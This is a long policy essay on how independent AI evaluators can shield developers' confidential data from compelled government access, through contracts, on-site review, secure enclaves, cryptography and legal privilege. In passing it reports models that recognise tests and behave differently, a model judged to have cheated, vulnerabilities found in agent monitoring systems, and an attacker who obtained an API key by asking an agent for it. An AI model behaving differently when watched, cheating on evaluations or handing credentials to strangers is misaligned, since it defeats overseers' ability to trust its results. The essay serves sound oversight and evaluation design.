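Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to check developers' safety and security claims against model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. They rank audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how little the auditor has to take on trust. They think the best current work reaches level one, and they recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level two would give evaluators much more non-public information than they have now.

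They think this is achievable because companies already share secrets, on controlled terms, with financial auditors, potential acquirers, penetration testers and product-testing laboratories. A financial auditor reads unpublished accounts and board minutes. A potential acquirer may examine customer contracts and source code before either side has committed to a deal. A penetration tester, paid to try to break into a company's systems, ends up with a list of its security holes. US prosecutors can subpoena all of these parties, and federal law gives auditors' working papers no general privilege, but companies accept the risk because they need the audit, the sale or the security test.

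The comparison with auditors is weaker evidence than it looks. The law requires listed companies to be audited, so opening their books does not show that they consider the risk small. Sales and penetration tests are better evidence because companies choose them. Company accounts also lose much of their sensitivity once the results are published, while a training method can stay valuable for longer. A government usually wants an auditor's file as evidence about the company, but it might also want an evaluator's file for its contents, for example to learn how to get past a model's safeguards. Large accounting firms also have lawyers who routinely handle subpoenas, and small non-profits do not.

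AI evaluators have one advantage over auditors of US-listed companies, whom US rules require to keep their working papers for seven years. Evaluators have no comparable general duty and can agree to delete theirs. This advantage might not last. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies and can demand their working papers. If the AI version had the same power, one more body could demand an evaluator's files. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors to give regulators full, unredacted reports in some cases, so their proposal protects developers' secrets mainly from competitors and the public.

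### METR's measures and its two incidents

METR has published more than most evaluators about how it protects developers' secrets. Its February 2026 post describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Staff put the level in the name of each chat channel and document, so that nobody has to remember how to treat it. Information about non-public models, including the developer's name, is at the most restricted end. Even colleagues who know which company is involved refer to it by the model's codename, as in "the playful-panda lab". For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its testing and analysis code that only the people on that project can open.

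Much of METR's confidentiality policy covers what staff say in conversation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. In the policy, METR warns them that the title of a calendar event can appear on a meeting-room display, and that confirming METR does not have access to a model also reveals information. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

METR's technical controls are similar to those of a security-conscious company. Staff log in with phishing-resistant keys, and most services accept only approved devices. For some sensitive files, METR uses client-side encryption in Google Workspace, so only authorised devices can decrypt them. If METR controls the keys, Google could hand over only unreadable files in response to a warrant, though the government could still demand readable copies from METR.

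METR's August 2026 post adds the four data categories described earlier, with information barriers around the upper two. It also describes how these measures performed in practice during the March theft, which began with a researcher who had no access to sensitive data and was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the largely AI-written application turned off its login check without warning, exposing the application to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so much computing that the extra traffic did not stand out.

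In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, tried stolen passwords, scanned METR's services and sent phishing messages to its staff. At about the same time, METR exposed the faulty query tool mentioned earlier. The database behind it should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly loaded some results from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the tool in passing but apparently did not discover the bug. METR then separated its public services from its internal systems and hired a security lead.

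Supporters of ordinary arrangements can fairly point out that, as far as anyone knows, no developer lost secrets in either incident. But the May incident shows that a tier system works only when people put data in the right tier. A rule to destroy sensitive transcripts after 90 days will likewise miss a copy left in the wrong database, and a government could still demand that copy.

Neither post mentions subpoenas, court orders or any other legal demand. METR says its confidentiality measures mainly address leaks in conversation and infrastructure, and also reduce the risk from insiders. Both posts are summaries, so METR may well have a private plan for legal demands. A developer relying only on the published measures would not know who at METR would receive an order, how quickly METR would warn it, or whether METR would fight the order.

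### The RUSI taskforce's controls

The most detailed attempt to set common security standards for evaluators has the same gap. Hurel and colleagues developed their framework in three online workshops between October and December 2025, which they supplemented with individual consultations. The 39 experts included evaluators, security specialists, government officials and staff of frontier developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

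Their seven categories of risk are theft, accidental exposure, stolen access, lingering access, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, and jailbreaks and other ways around safety controls. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build a similar model. Model manipulation includes planting a hidden backdoor.

The study rates each risk for several kinds of access. It rates access to evaluation data and results as among the least dangerous overall, but with a high risk of accidental exposure.

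Hurel and colleagues limited the study to access by evaluation companies and independent researchers, and excluded access by regulators and law enforcement. That boundary is reasonable for a study of cybersecurity, but it meant the taskforce never had to consider what an evaluator should do when an official orders it to hand over data.

Some of the taskforce's recommended controls would still reduce what a government could later obtain from an evaluator. The taskforce recommends that evaluators ask for no more access than a test needs, that credentials expire automatically, and that contracts require the destruction of data. It also suggests "no-export environments", in which an evaluator can work with model weights but cannot take them away. The recommended duty to report security breaches would probably not help, because a lawful order is not a breach. A developer that wants to be told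 about subpoenas needs a separate contract clause.

### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's pilot of February and March 2026 shows how much developers will share under a negotiated contract. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast its capabilities were improving. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), companies privately reported incidents involving their own AI agents. METR also had enough architectural information to conclude that each company's best model could not reason at length without writing its reasoning down, which matters for safety because monitors can read that reasoning.

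Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that negotiated the agreements for METR, says the public report came to more than 300 pages. METR first wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer then approved which non-public information METR could publish. Developers could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. Until they gave this approval, they could also withdraw without METR revealing that they had taken part. But they had no right to approve the public report itself, and they saw a draft only a week before publication. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, by contrast, was all under NDA, and METR has said it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

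The pilot is good evidence that contracts are enough to get developers to share information, since all four competitors stayed to the end. It is much weaker evidence that contracts protect that information from compelled access. The right to withdraw silently protected a developer from unwelcome publication, but METR's staff would still have known what they had learned, and any records METR kept could still have been subpoenaed. The private reports would also save an investigator work, because METR had already picked out the important facts about each company.

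### Evaluators on the developer's premises

A developer can avoid much of this problem by keeping the records itself and having the evaluator come in to use them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict NDA. METR had already tried a version of this at Anthropic, where one of its staff spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If the notes on such vulnerabilities stay on the developer's computers, a subpoena to the evaluator will not produce them.

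In September 2026 the two leading developers promised to make such arrangements permanent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators "employee-like access" to check its training and safety practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "we will do the same", as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports.

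Anthropic began hosting independent evaluators in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can see safety material the company cannot make public, and can publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions in a few agreed areas. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that other METR researchers cannot see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects.

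These terms leave most of the records in Anthropic's custody. If the government subpoenaed METR for them, METR could answer that the files are on Anthropic's machines and belong to Anthropic. The government might reply that METR controls them because its staff can open them. US courts usually ask whether the subpoenaed party has a legal right to obtain the documents, though some also consider its practical ability to get them. The contract can strengthen METR's answer by barring evaluators from copying or removing files and letting Anthropic end their access at any time.

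Anthropic also withholds customer data, communications with its lawyers and, in general, details of model architecture. Its stated worry about architecture is that evaluators may also work for other companies. A company that voluntarily shows legal advice to an outsider can lose the right to keep it from a court, so sharing that advice with an evaluator could let a government demand documents it otherwise could not.

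On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to unreleased models and relevant training data. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

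On-site review has drawbacks for the evaluator. An evaluator that keeps no records has little evidence if the developer later disputes a finding. It may also have to run its private test questions on the developer's hardware, where the developer could read them. In October, developers were considering even closer monitoring, including having their employees observe embedded teams as they work, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

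On-site review still leaves the information within the government's reach. The government can order the developer to hand over its files and require the evaluators to testify about what they remember. But with on-site review, the government has to go to the developer for the documents, and the developer can then defend its secrets in its own name.

### Contract terms for government demands

When the evaluator does hold records, the contract can prepare for a demand in four main ways.

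The contract can require the evaluator to tell the developer about a government demand for data within a day or two, and before handing anything over. This usually works for subpoenas and FTC demands, but a secrecy order on the evaluator or its cloud host prevents it. Some technology companies have tried to get around such orders by regularly stating that they have received none, so that a missing statement serves as a warning. The legal status of this practice is uncertain.

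Under a **duty to contest**, the evaluator promises to object to the demand, or to let the developer take over the objection at the developer's expense. The second version is often better because the developer knows why the material is sensitive and can afford the lawyers. The developer may also be able to appeal sooner. Someone who receives a subpoena must normally disobey it and risk contempt before appealing. Under *Perlman v. United States* (1918), the owner of documents held by someone else can sometimes appeal at once, because the holder has little reason to risk contempt on the owner's behalf.

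At best, this duty delays and narrows disclosure. An evaluator that receives a demand under a secrecy order can still challenge it, but the developer cannot help explain the harm. If the order went to the host instead, only the host can object. An evaluator under a preservation duty can still bring a challenge, but it must keep the records intact until the court decides.

Under **minimal retention**, the evaluator agrees to keep only what it needs, such as scores and short notes instead of full transcripts. This is the most reliable of the four because no order, secret or otherwise, can obtain a file that does not exist. A duty to preserve records covers those the evaluator has when the duty begins and relevant ones it makes afterwards, but does not generally require it to create any. Minimal retention does weaken research. For example, nobody could use the scores alone to recheck METR's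 judgement of when GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated.

**Deletion dates.** The evaluator promises to destroy its remaining records by a fixed date, such as 90 days after its report. A secrecy order does not by itself stop the evaluator from deleting its own copies. But once the evaluator has good reason to expect an investigation or lawsuit, it has a legal duty to preserve records, which overrides the contract. METR probably has had such reason since the FTC opened its inquiry.

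A cloud provider may still hold an evaluator's files after the evaluator deletes them on the agreed date. Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators can require the provider to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they renew the request. They do not need a court order, and the provider does not have to tell the customer. The evaluator could therefore sincerely assure the developer that the files were gone while the provider still had a copy.

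Private lawsuits can have the same effect. In May 2025, a federal court hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had erased. The obligation lasted until September. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because it had never stored their logs.

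## The case for evaluations in which no one holds readable secrets

Deleting a developer's secrets does not protect them if the host has already kept a copy. Some researchers would instead design the test so that neither the evaluator nor its host ever has the secrets in readable form. The evaluator would then have no readable secrets that a government could force it to hand over.

In these designs, a sealed computation runs the evaluator's questions on the developer's model and releases only an agreed result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure devices attached to AI chips, describes the goal as each side learning nothing about the other's secrets beyond the final result. The evaluation adds only that result to C_E, the information a government can compel from the evaluator, and nothing readable to C_H, the information it can compel from the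 host. The developer still has its model, so the evaluation does not shrink C_M, the information a government can compel from the developer.

Researchers designed most of these systems to keep test questions out of training data and to prevent the theft of model weights. Protection against government demands is a side benefit, and the trials so far have not tested it.

### How a secure enclave works

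A company that rents out a server can normally read whatever is in the server's memory. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory to prevent this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works, starting with the chip.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers, unique to each chip, into the hardware. The chip derives a private key and a matching public key from these numbers, and uses the private key to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The protection fails if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates.

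Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. A host that received a warrant during a test could therefore copy the memory and the disk but not read them, unless someone had physically attacked the chip or ordered its maker to help. When the enclave stops after the test, the chip destroys the temporary key, so no working key remains for the memory or the disk.

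Encryption hides data from the host but not from the software inside the enclave. If that software lets an administrator log in remotely, the administrator can read everything. The parties therefore need to know exactly which software is running, and the chip provides this information by measuring each layer as it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the software. In a common scheme, the fingerprints form a chain:

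m_i = H(m_{i−1} ‖ L_i).

Here L_i is the i-th layer of software, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two inputs. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Because each value depends on the previous one, a change to any layer changes the final value, m_n.

The chip then produces an attestation, which is a signed report containing a random number r that the person checking has just supplied, a public key k that the enclave created when it started, and m_n. The developer and the evaluator each check the manufacturer's signature, confirm that r is the number they sent (which rules out an old report), and compare m_n with the value they expect. They send data only after these checks pass, through an encrypted channel that is tied to k and ends inside the enclave.

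To know which fingerprint to expect, the parties need reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces a bit-for-bit identical program. Anyone can then rebuild the software from public code and calculate the fingerprint. If a government secretly ordered the host to load a modified operating system that copied out the data, the fingerprint would no longer match, and the parties would refuse to send anything.

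The lowest layers are an exception because chip makers keep their microcode and some firmware closed, so nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this because the same company's keys already sign the attestation. They add that every user of the hardware gets the same low-level code, so a host cannot alter it to target one customer.

### How two parties share an enclave

These protections shield one customer from its host. A double-blind evaluation must also protect two customers from each other, so that the developer cannot see the evaluator's questions and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. In the system that Trask and colleagues used, the open-source library PySyft manages the exchange.

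One party rents the enclave and can switch it off, but has no other privileges. Each party can upload a mock version of its model or test so the other can write code that fits the real one. Both then upload their real code and data, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code. It sends the results to whichever party they agreed on, and the parties then shut it down.

Approving code is difficult when the code is secret, as a developer's code for running its model often is. PySyft lets a party hide parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The idea is that a secret program consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that are not secret individually. The evaluator cannot read the hidden code but can be confident that it does not send the questions anywhere.

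Joint approval also gives some protection against compelled access. If a government orders the evaluator to propose code that would release the weights, the developer can still refuse to approve it. A government with power over both could order both to cooperate, but it could also order the developer to hand over the weights directly.

Joint approval limits oversight because the developer can veto any test it dislikes. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) support the technology but suggest that legislation may have to require developers to accept important research they would otherwise refuse.

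### The trials of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, ran a small trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the trial used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of a secret Anthropic model, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. Both went into an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a processor for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation.

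The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The trial exposed some information that a real test would need to hide. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, and, as Beers and Toner report, Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code.

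OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial missed the main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets. On 27 August 2026, Google announced trials that came much closer, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, whose weights are secret. It ran in an enclave on a single H100 in Google's cloud.

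AVERI, a non-profit research institute for AI auditing, tested the model on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

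These trials are much better evidence than the 2024 rehearsal because both sides had something to lose. But staff of the participating organisations wrote the technical paper. It reports no scores, does not say how many prompts the evaluators used and describes no attempt to break the set-up.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses. Gemini's software included proprietary functions that Google judged too difficult to replace for this project, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against an approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody can independently reproduce individual builds because each uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

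AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the theory requires. In the theory, the host and the chip maker would have to collude to read the data, so users can rely on the enclave if they think collusion is unlikely. Google was the developer, host and verifier in the trial, and Intel and NVIDIA supplied the protected hardware. All three are US companies, so a single government could lawfully order all of them to cooperate, whatever their own incentives.

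In the AILuminate test, AVERI also decrypted the prompts and outputs, and its staff judged the outputs, although the paper's diagram of the method shows only aggregate results leaving the enclave. AVERI therefore had readable answers to questions about weapons and cyberattacks, which a government could demand for as long as AVERI kept them. An automatic scorer inside the enclave would avoid this, but people could not then check its scoring.

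Computing overhead is a smaller problem. The paper puts it at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post by Apsey and colleagues, not from the trial. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, measured the slowdown from an enclave on an H100 at about 1% for Llama2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and about 18% for a much smaller language model. Trask and colleagues think the main bottleneck is now the human work of drafting legal agreements and reviewing code.

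Model size is a bigger problem, because the H100 in the trial has only 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, which would take at least 13 such processors, and the largest models are bigger. Evaluating them would require many enclaves with encrypted connections between them. According to the 2024 trial's report, the timing of messages between processors could reveal proprietary information about the model. Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as future work.

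Another question is whether the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. *Attestable Audits* (2025) addresses this with a prototype on Amazon's enclaves. The model and the test are loaded into the enclave, which runs the benchmark and signs the results. Users can then check a public registry to confirm that they are dealing with the audited model. The registry doesn't need to contain the test questions or the weights, so a government that examined it would learn nothing new.

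### Access to a model's internals

The 2026 trials tested only the model's outputs. Apollo Research (2026) argues that such tests will become less reliable, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Their written reasoning does not always show this recognition, so evaluators may have to look for signs of it in the models' internal activity. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, likewise argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find hidden risks.

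An enclave could allow this without giving the evaluator a copy of the weights, but the evaluator's measurements could still reveal the weights unless there were limits on what it could take away. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W to produce y = Wx, and that x has 4,096 entries. An evaluator that recorded 4,096 linearly independent inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and the exact outputs as the columns of Y, could calculate the layer's weights as W = YX⁻¹.

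*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), would address this by adding two components to an ordinary enclave. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" would give evaluators a standard set of measurements without exposing the raw parameters. For example, it might return a score for how strongly the model's activity resembles a known pattern for deception, but not the activity itself. A "governed egress pipeline" would control what leaves the enclave, to limit how much an evaluator could reconstruct. The design is meant to let evaluators look for suppressed abilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried but failed to remove.

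Limiting how much data an evaluator can take away protects a model's weights well but short secrets badly. An evaluator that takes away 1,000 scores of two bytes each has 2 kilobytes of data. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the scores can contain only a tiny fraction of it. But 2 kilobytes is enough for a summary of the model's architecture, so someone still has to check what the released numbers mean.

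The proposal describes three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently, so that more developers might find one acceptable. According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production. The measurement layer is a design that engineers still have to build and test, and the paper calls for a limited pilot facility.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has published a similar architecture. Tinfoil (2026), a company whose enclave platform Pour Demain used, describes a test harness that lets evaluators record a model's internal activity and alter it to see how the model's behaviour changes. The harness restricts and monitors the data they export. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in the idea, so its description is not independent evidence that the controls work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds broad academic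 agreement that secure infrastructure can support deeper scrutiny, but also a gap between what is possible and what developers and auditors use.

Even a finished system would cover only part of an evaluator's work, because measuring a model's internals cannot replace documents and interviews about training or safety incidents. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests putting a trusted language model inside the sealed environment to read such material and report only its conclusions. The language model would replace the neutral intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues proposed, so no additional organisation would hold readable files. However, both sides would have to rely on the language model's judgement, and they could not fully check its reasoning without seeing the documents.

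### Cryptographic alternatives

Enclaves depend on their manufacturers. Two cryptographic methods avoid this, at a much higher cost.

With secure multi-party computation, two parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. An evaluator and a developer could test a model this way without a shared machine or a trusted chip. A government would gain nothing by compelling a host to hand over data, and neither party would have the other's secret. To share a number x, a party can split it into a random number a and the remainder x − a, and send the other party one piece. Each piece alone looks random. The parties can add numbers shared this way without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word.

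Rajore and colleagues tested Llama2-7B with a system called EzPC. Each sample of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) took 12.27 seconds, about 230 times as long as the 0.054 seconds it took in an enclave. The full test of 5,153 samples would take about 17.6 hours instead of under 5 minutes, and the parties would exchange almost 199,000 gigabytes of data, or about 39 gigabytes per sample. Rajore and colleagues call this "tractable", which is fair for short multiple-choice questions but would be hard to defend for agents that write for hours. EzPC also requires both parties to follow the protocol honestly and to know the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret.

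A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that hides the weights but prevents the developer from changing them later. For each question x and answer y, it then proves that the committed weights produced y from x. This stops the developer from swapping in a better-behaved model for the test. But the developer has to see the questions to answer them, so the method protects only the developer's secrets. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

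| Method | What it establishes | What it hides from the other party | Reported cost | Largest model in that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | That the chip ran the approved software | Weights, architecture and questions | 0.054 seconds per sample | 7 billion parameters |
| Multi-party computation | The joint result, if both parties follow the protocol | Weights and questions | 12.27 seconds per sample | 7 billion parameters |
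| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed weights gave this answer | Weights only | Under 15 minutes per proof | 13 billion parameters |

The figures in the table date from 2024, and the cryptographic methods have probably become more efficient since. They would still have to improve a great deal to handle a current frontier model. For now, an evaluator that wants to hide both the questions and the weights in a large test has to use an enclave and trust its manufacturer.

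### Keys split between countries

An evaluator could keep evidence for a later dispute with the developer by storing an encrypted archive and splitting its key among organisations in different countries. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret so that a chosen number of holders can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

A toy example shows how it works. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The evaluator picks a random number, say 17, and calculates

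f(x) = 42 + 17x (mod 97),

where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. The holders receive f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93. The first two can subtract their shares to find 17, and then subtract 17 from 59 to get 42. The first holder alone learns nothing, because for every possible key there is some random number that would also have produced 59. Real keys are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

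Suppose the three holders are the evaluator in California, a law firm in Switzerland and a university in Singapore. The US government could compel the evaluator to produce its share, but it would need a second one, and to get it would normally have to ask the Swiss or Singaporean authorities for help. They could refuse or impose conditions. Spreading the shares across countries therefore adds a legal obstacle to the technical one, even if the US order is secret.

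The arrangement fails if the holders are not independent. A share held by the evaluator's Swiss subsidiary would add little, because the evaluator would still control it. The contracts also should not let the evaluator demand the other shares, because a court might order it to do so. Two friendly governments could also cooperate. Requiring all three shares would make this harder, but the archive would then be lost if any holder lost its share, and any of the three governments could block access by forbidding its holder to cooperate.

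Someone also has to create the key and, in a dispute, put it back together. If the evaluator does either step on an ordinary computer, it holds the whole key, which a government can then demand. The parties could do both steps inside an enclave, but they would again depend on the chip maker. None of the trials described above used split keys.

### Verification between rival states

Governments that want to check each other's AI projects face a harder version of the same problem, because the party that wants the secrets is a state. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that two countries could test a model in an enclave that runs only code both have approved. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The same doubt applies to a commercial evaluation if a government is determined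 to see the data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes several independent checks, so that no single chip or supplier has to be trustworthy. The technical options include security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure power use. Both countries in an agreement would vet the devices, and some of the analysis would run on small computing clusters that both had physically secured. Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress, and they caution that a badly designed system could expose secrets and concentrate power.

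A simpler design keeps the readable evidence at the monitored facility. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires that confidential data never leave the facility, even in encrypted form. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that devices at the facility record what its computers do, but the inspecting side receives only signed hashes of the records. The inspecting side can later pick some hashes at random and require the monitored side to run the matching records through a secure test environment. If the monitored side has altered a record, its hash will no longer match the signed one.

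An outside evaluator could work on a developer's premises, leave the transcripts there and take away only their hashes. In a later dispute, the evaluator could use the hashes to prove that a transcript was the original, and a developer that had deleted one would have to explain why. A government that seized the evaluator's files would get only the hashes, which don't reveal what the transcripts say. This would protect the developer from foreign governments with power over the evaluator, but the developer's own government could still demand the transcripts because the developer would have all of them.

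### What remains readable, and whom the parties must trust

After a double-blind evaluation, the following material can still exist in readable form:

- **Results.** The evaluator has the scores and, if its staff judged the answers themselves, the answers too.
- **The original secrets.** The developer still has the weights and the evaluator still has the questions, so a government can demand each from its owner.
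- **Code and logs.** The parties have the code they reviewed and approved. In the 2024 trial they also had a shared log of every action in the project.
- **Reports and correspondence.** These include contracts, drafts, and passages that the developer asked the evaluator to cut.
- **Background material.** Incident records, training details and interview notes stay outside the enclave unless the parties find a way to analyse them inside it.
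- **Staff memory.** People can still testify about results after deleting them.

The parties also have to trust several organisations and people:

- **The chip makers**, which protect the signing keys and write firmware that nobody else can rebuild.
- **The host**, which has physical access to the machine even though it cannot read the memory in normal operation.
- **The attestation service**, if the parties use one instead of checking the chip's report themselves.
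- **The software's authors and reviewers**, because a flaw in any layer can expose the data, and because at least one honest person has to rebuild the software and compare the fingerprints.
- **Each other.** The evaluator relies on the developer to load the model it really uses, and the developer relies on the evaluator not to hide extra information in the results.

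## The case for legal protection of evaluation records

Contracts and sealed computation both leave an evaluator with some readable material that a government could demand. The power to demand records comes from a statute or from court rules, so another law can narrow it but a private agreement cannot. Legislatures have passed such laws for health research, cybersecurity and aviation to encourage people to share information they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

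The laws in those fields, together with some treaties, offer four kinds of protection:

- a bar on the demand itself;
- a limit on what the government may do with the information, or on whom it may pass it to;
- a duty of secrecy on the authority that receives it;
- immunity for an international body that holds the records.

Only the bar and the immunity stop a government from reading a record. With the other two, the government reads it under conditions.

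### Certificates that bar the demand

A certificate of confidentiality protects people who take part in sensitive health research, such as a study of illegal drug use. Congress created these certificates for drug research in 1970 and later extended them. Under 42 U.S.C. § 241, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must now issue a certificate for federally funded research that collects identifiable, sensitive information, and may issue one on request for other research.

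The section makes this information "immune from the legal process". Unless the person concerned consents, the researcher may not disclose it in any federal, state or local civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceeding, and nobody can use it as evidence. This wording covers grand jury subpoenas, FTC demands and congressional subpoenas. It also covers "all copies", so a prosecutor should not be able to get the information from the researcher's cloud provider instead.

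Outside legal proceedings, a researcher may disclose information only if another law requires it (for example, a duty to report an infectious disease), if the person it concerns consents, whether for medical treatment or another purpose, or if it is for other research that follows the federal rules on human subjects.

Before Congress changed the law in 2016, a researcher with a certificate of confidentiality could choose whether to identify participants. Now the researcher must refuse. A similar rule would help an AI evaluator that depends on good relations with officials, because they could not press it to cooperate voluntarily if the law forbade it.

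The certificates themselves are of little use to AI evaluators, because they cover only information about individuals. An evaluator might get one for an uplift study, in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a model's help. The certificate would protect the volunteers' identities but not the developer's secrets.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a closer model because it protects an institution's candid account of its own failures, which is much of what a developer gives an evaluator. The Act lets a hospital send reports and analyses of its errors to an outside patient safety organisation. Litigants and officials generally cannot subpoena this "patient safety work product". The text that CustomsMobile reproduces also exempts it from public-records laws and makes it inadmissible in civil, criminal and administrative proceedings, with listed exceptions.

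### Limits on what the government may do with information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. It protects "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or details of a security flaw, and "defensive measures" against threats. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) points out that the Act does not specifically address AI. A transcript in which a model finds a flaw in real software would arguably contain an indicator, but a score on a biology test would not.

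The Act's text, in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, sets four main limits on information that a company shares with the federal government:

- **Public records.** Agencies must withhold it "without discretion" from people who request it under federal or state public-records laws.
- **Privilege.** Sharing it does not waive "any applicable privilege or protection provided by law", including trade secret protection.
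- **Purpose.** Agencies may use it only for listed purposes. These are cybersecurity, specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, serious threats to children, and the prosecution of certain crimes, including espionage and trade secret theft.
- **Regulation.** No level of government may use it "to regulate, including an enforcement action, the lawful activities" of a company. It may, however, inform new rules on cybersecurity.

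These limits apply to the copy that the company shares. The Act preserves "legally compelled participation in a Federal investigation", so an evaluator could share a transcript under the Act and then receive an FTC demand for the original. The Act also does not override private contracts, so an evaluator under an NDA would still need the developer's permission to share anything.

Congress has also attached such limits to compulsory reporting. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. According to the text on CustomsMobile, these reports are exempt from public-records laws and do not waive privilege.

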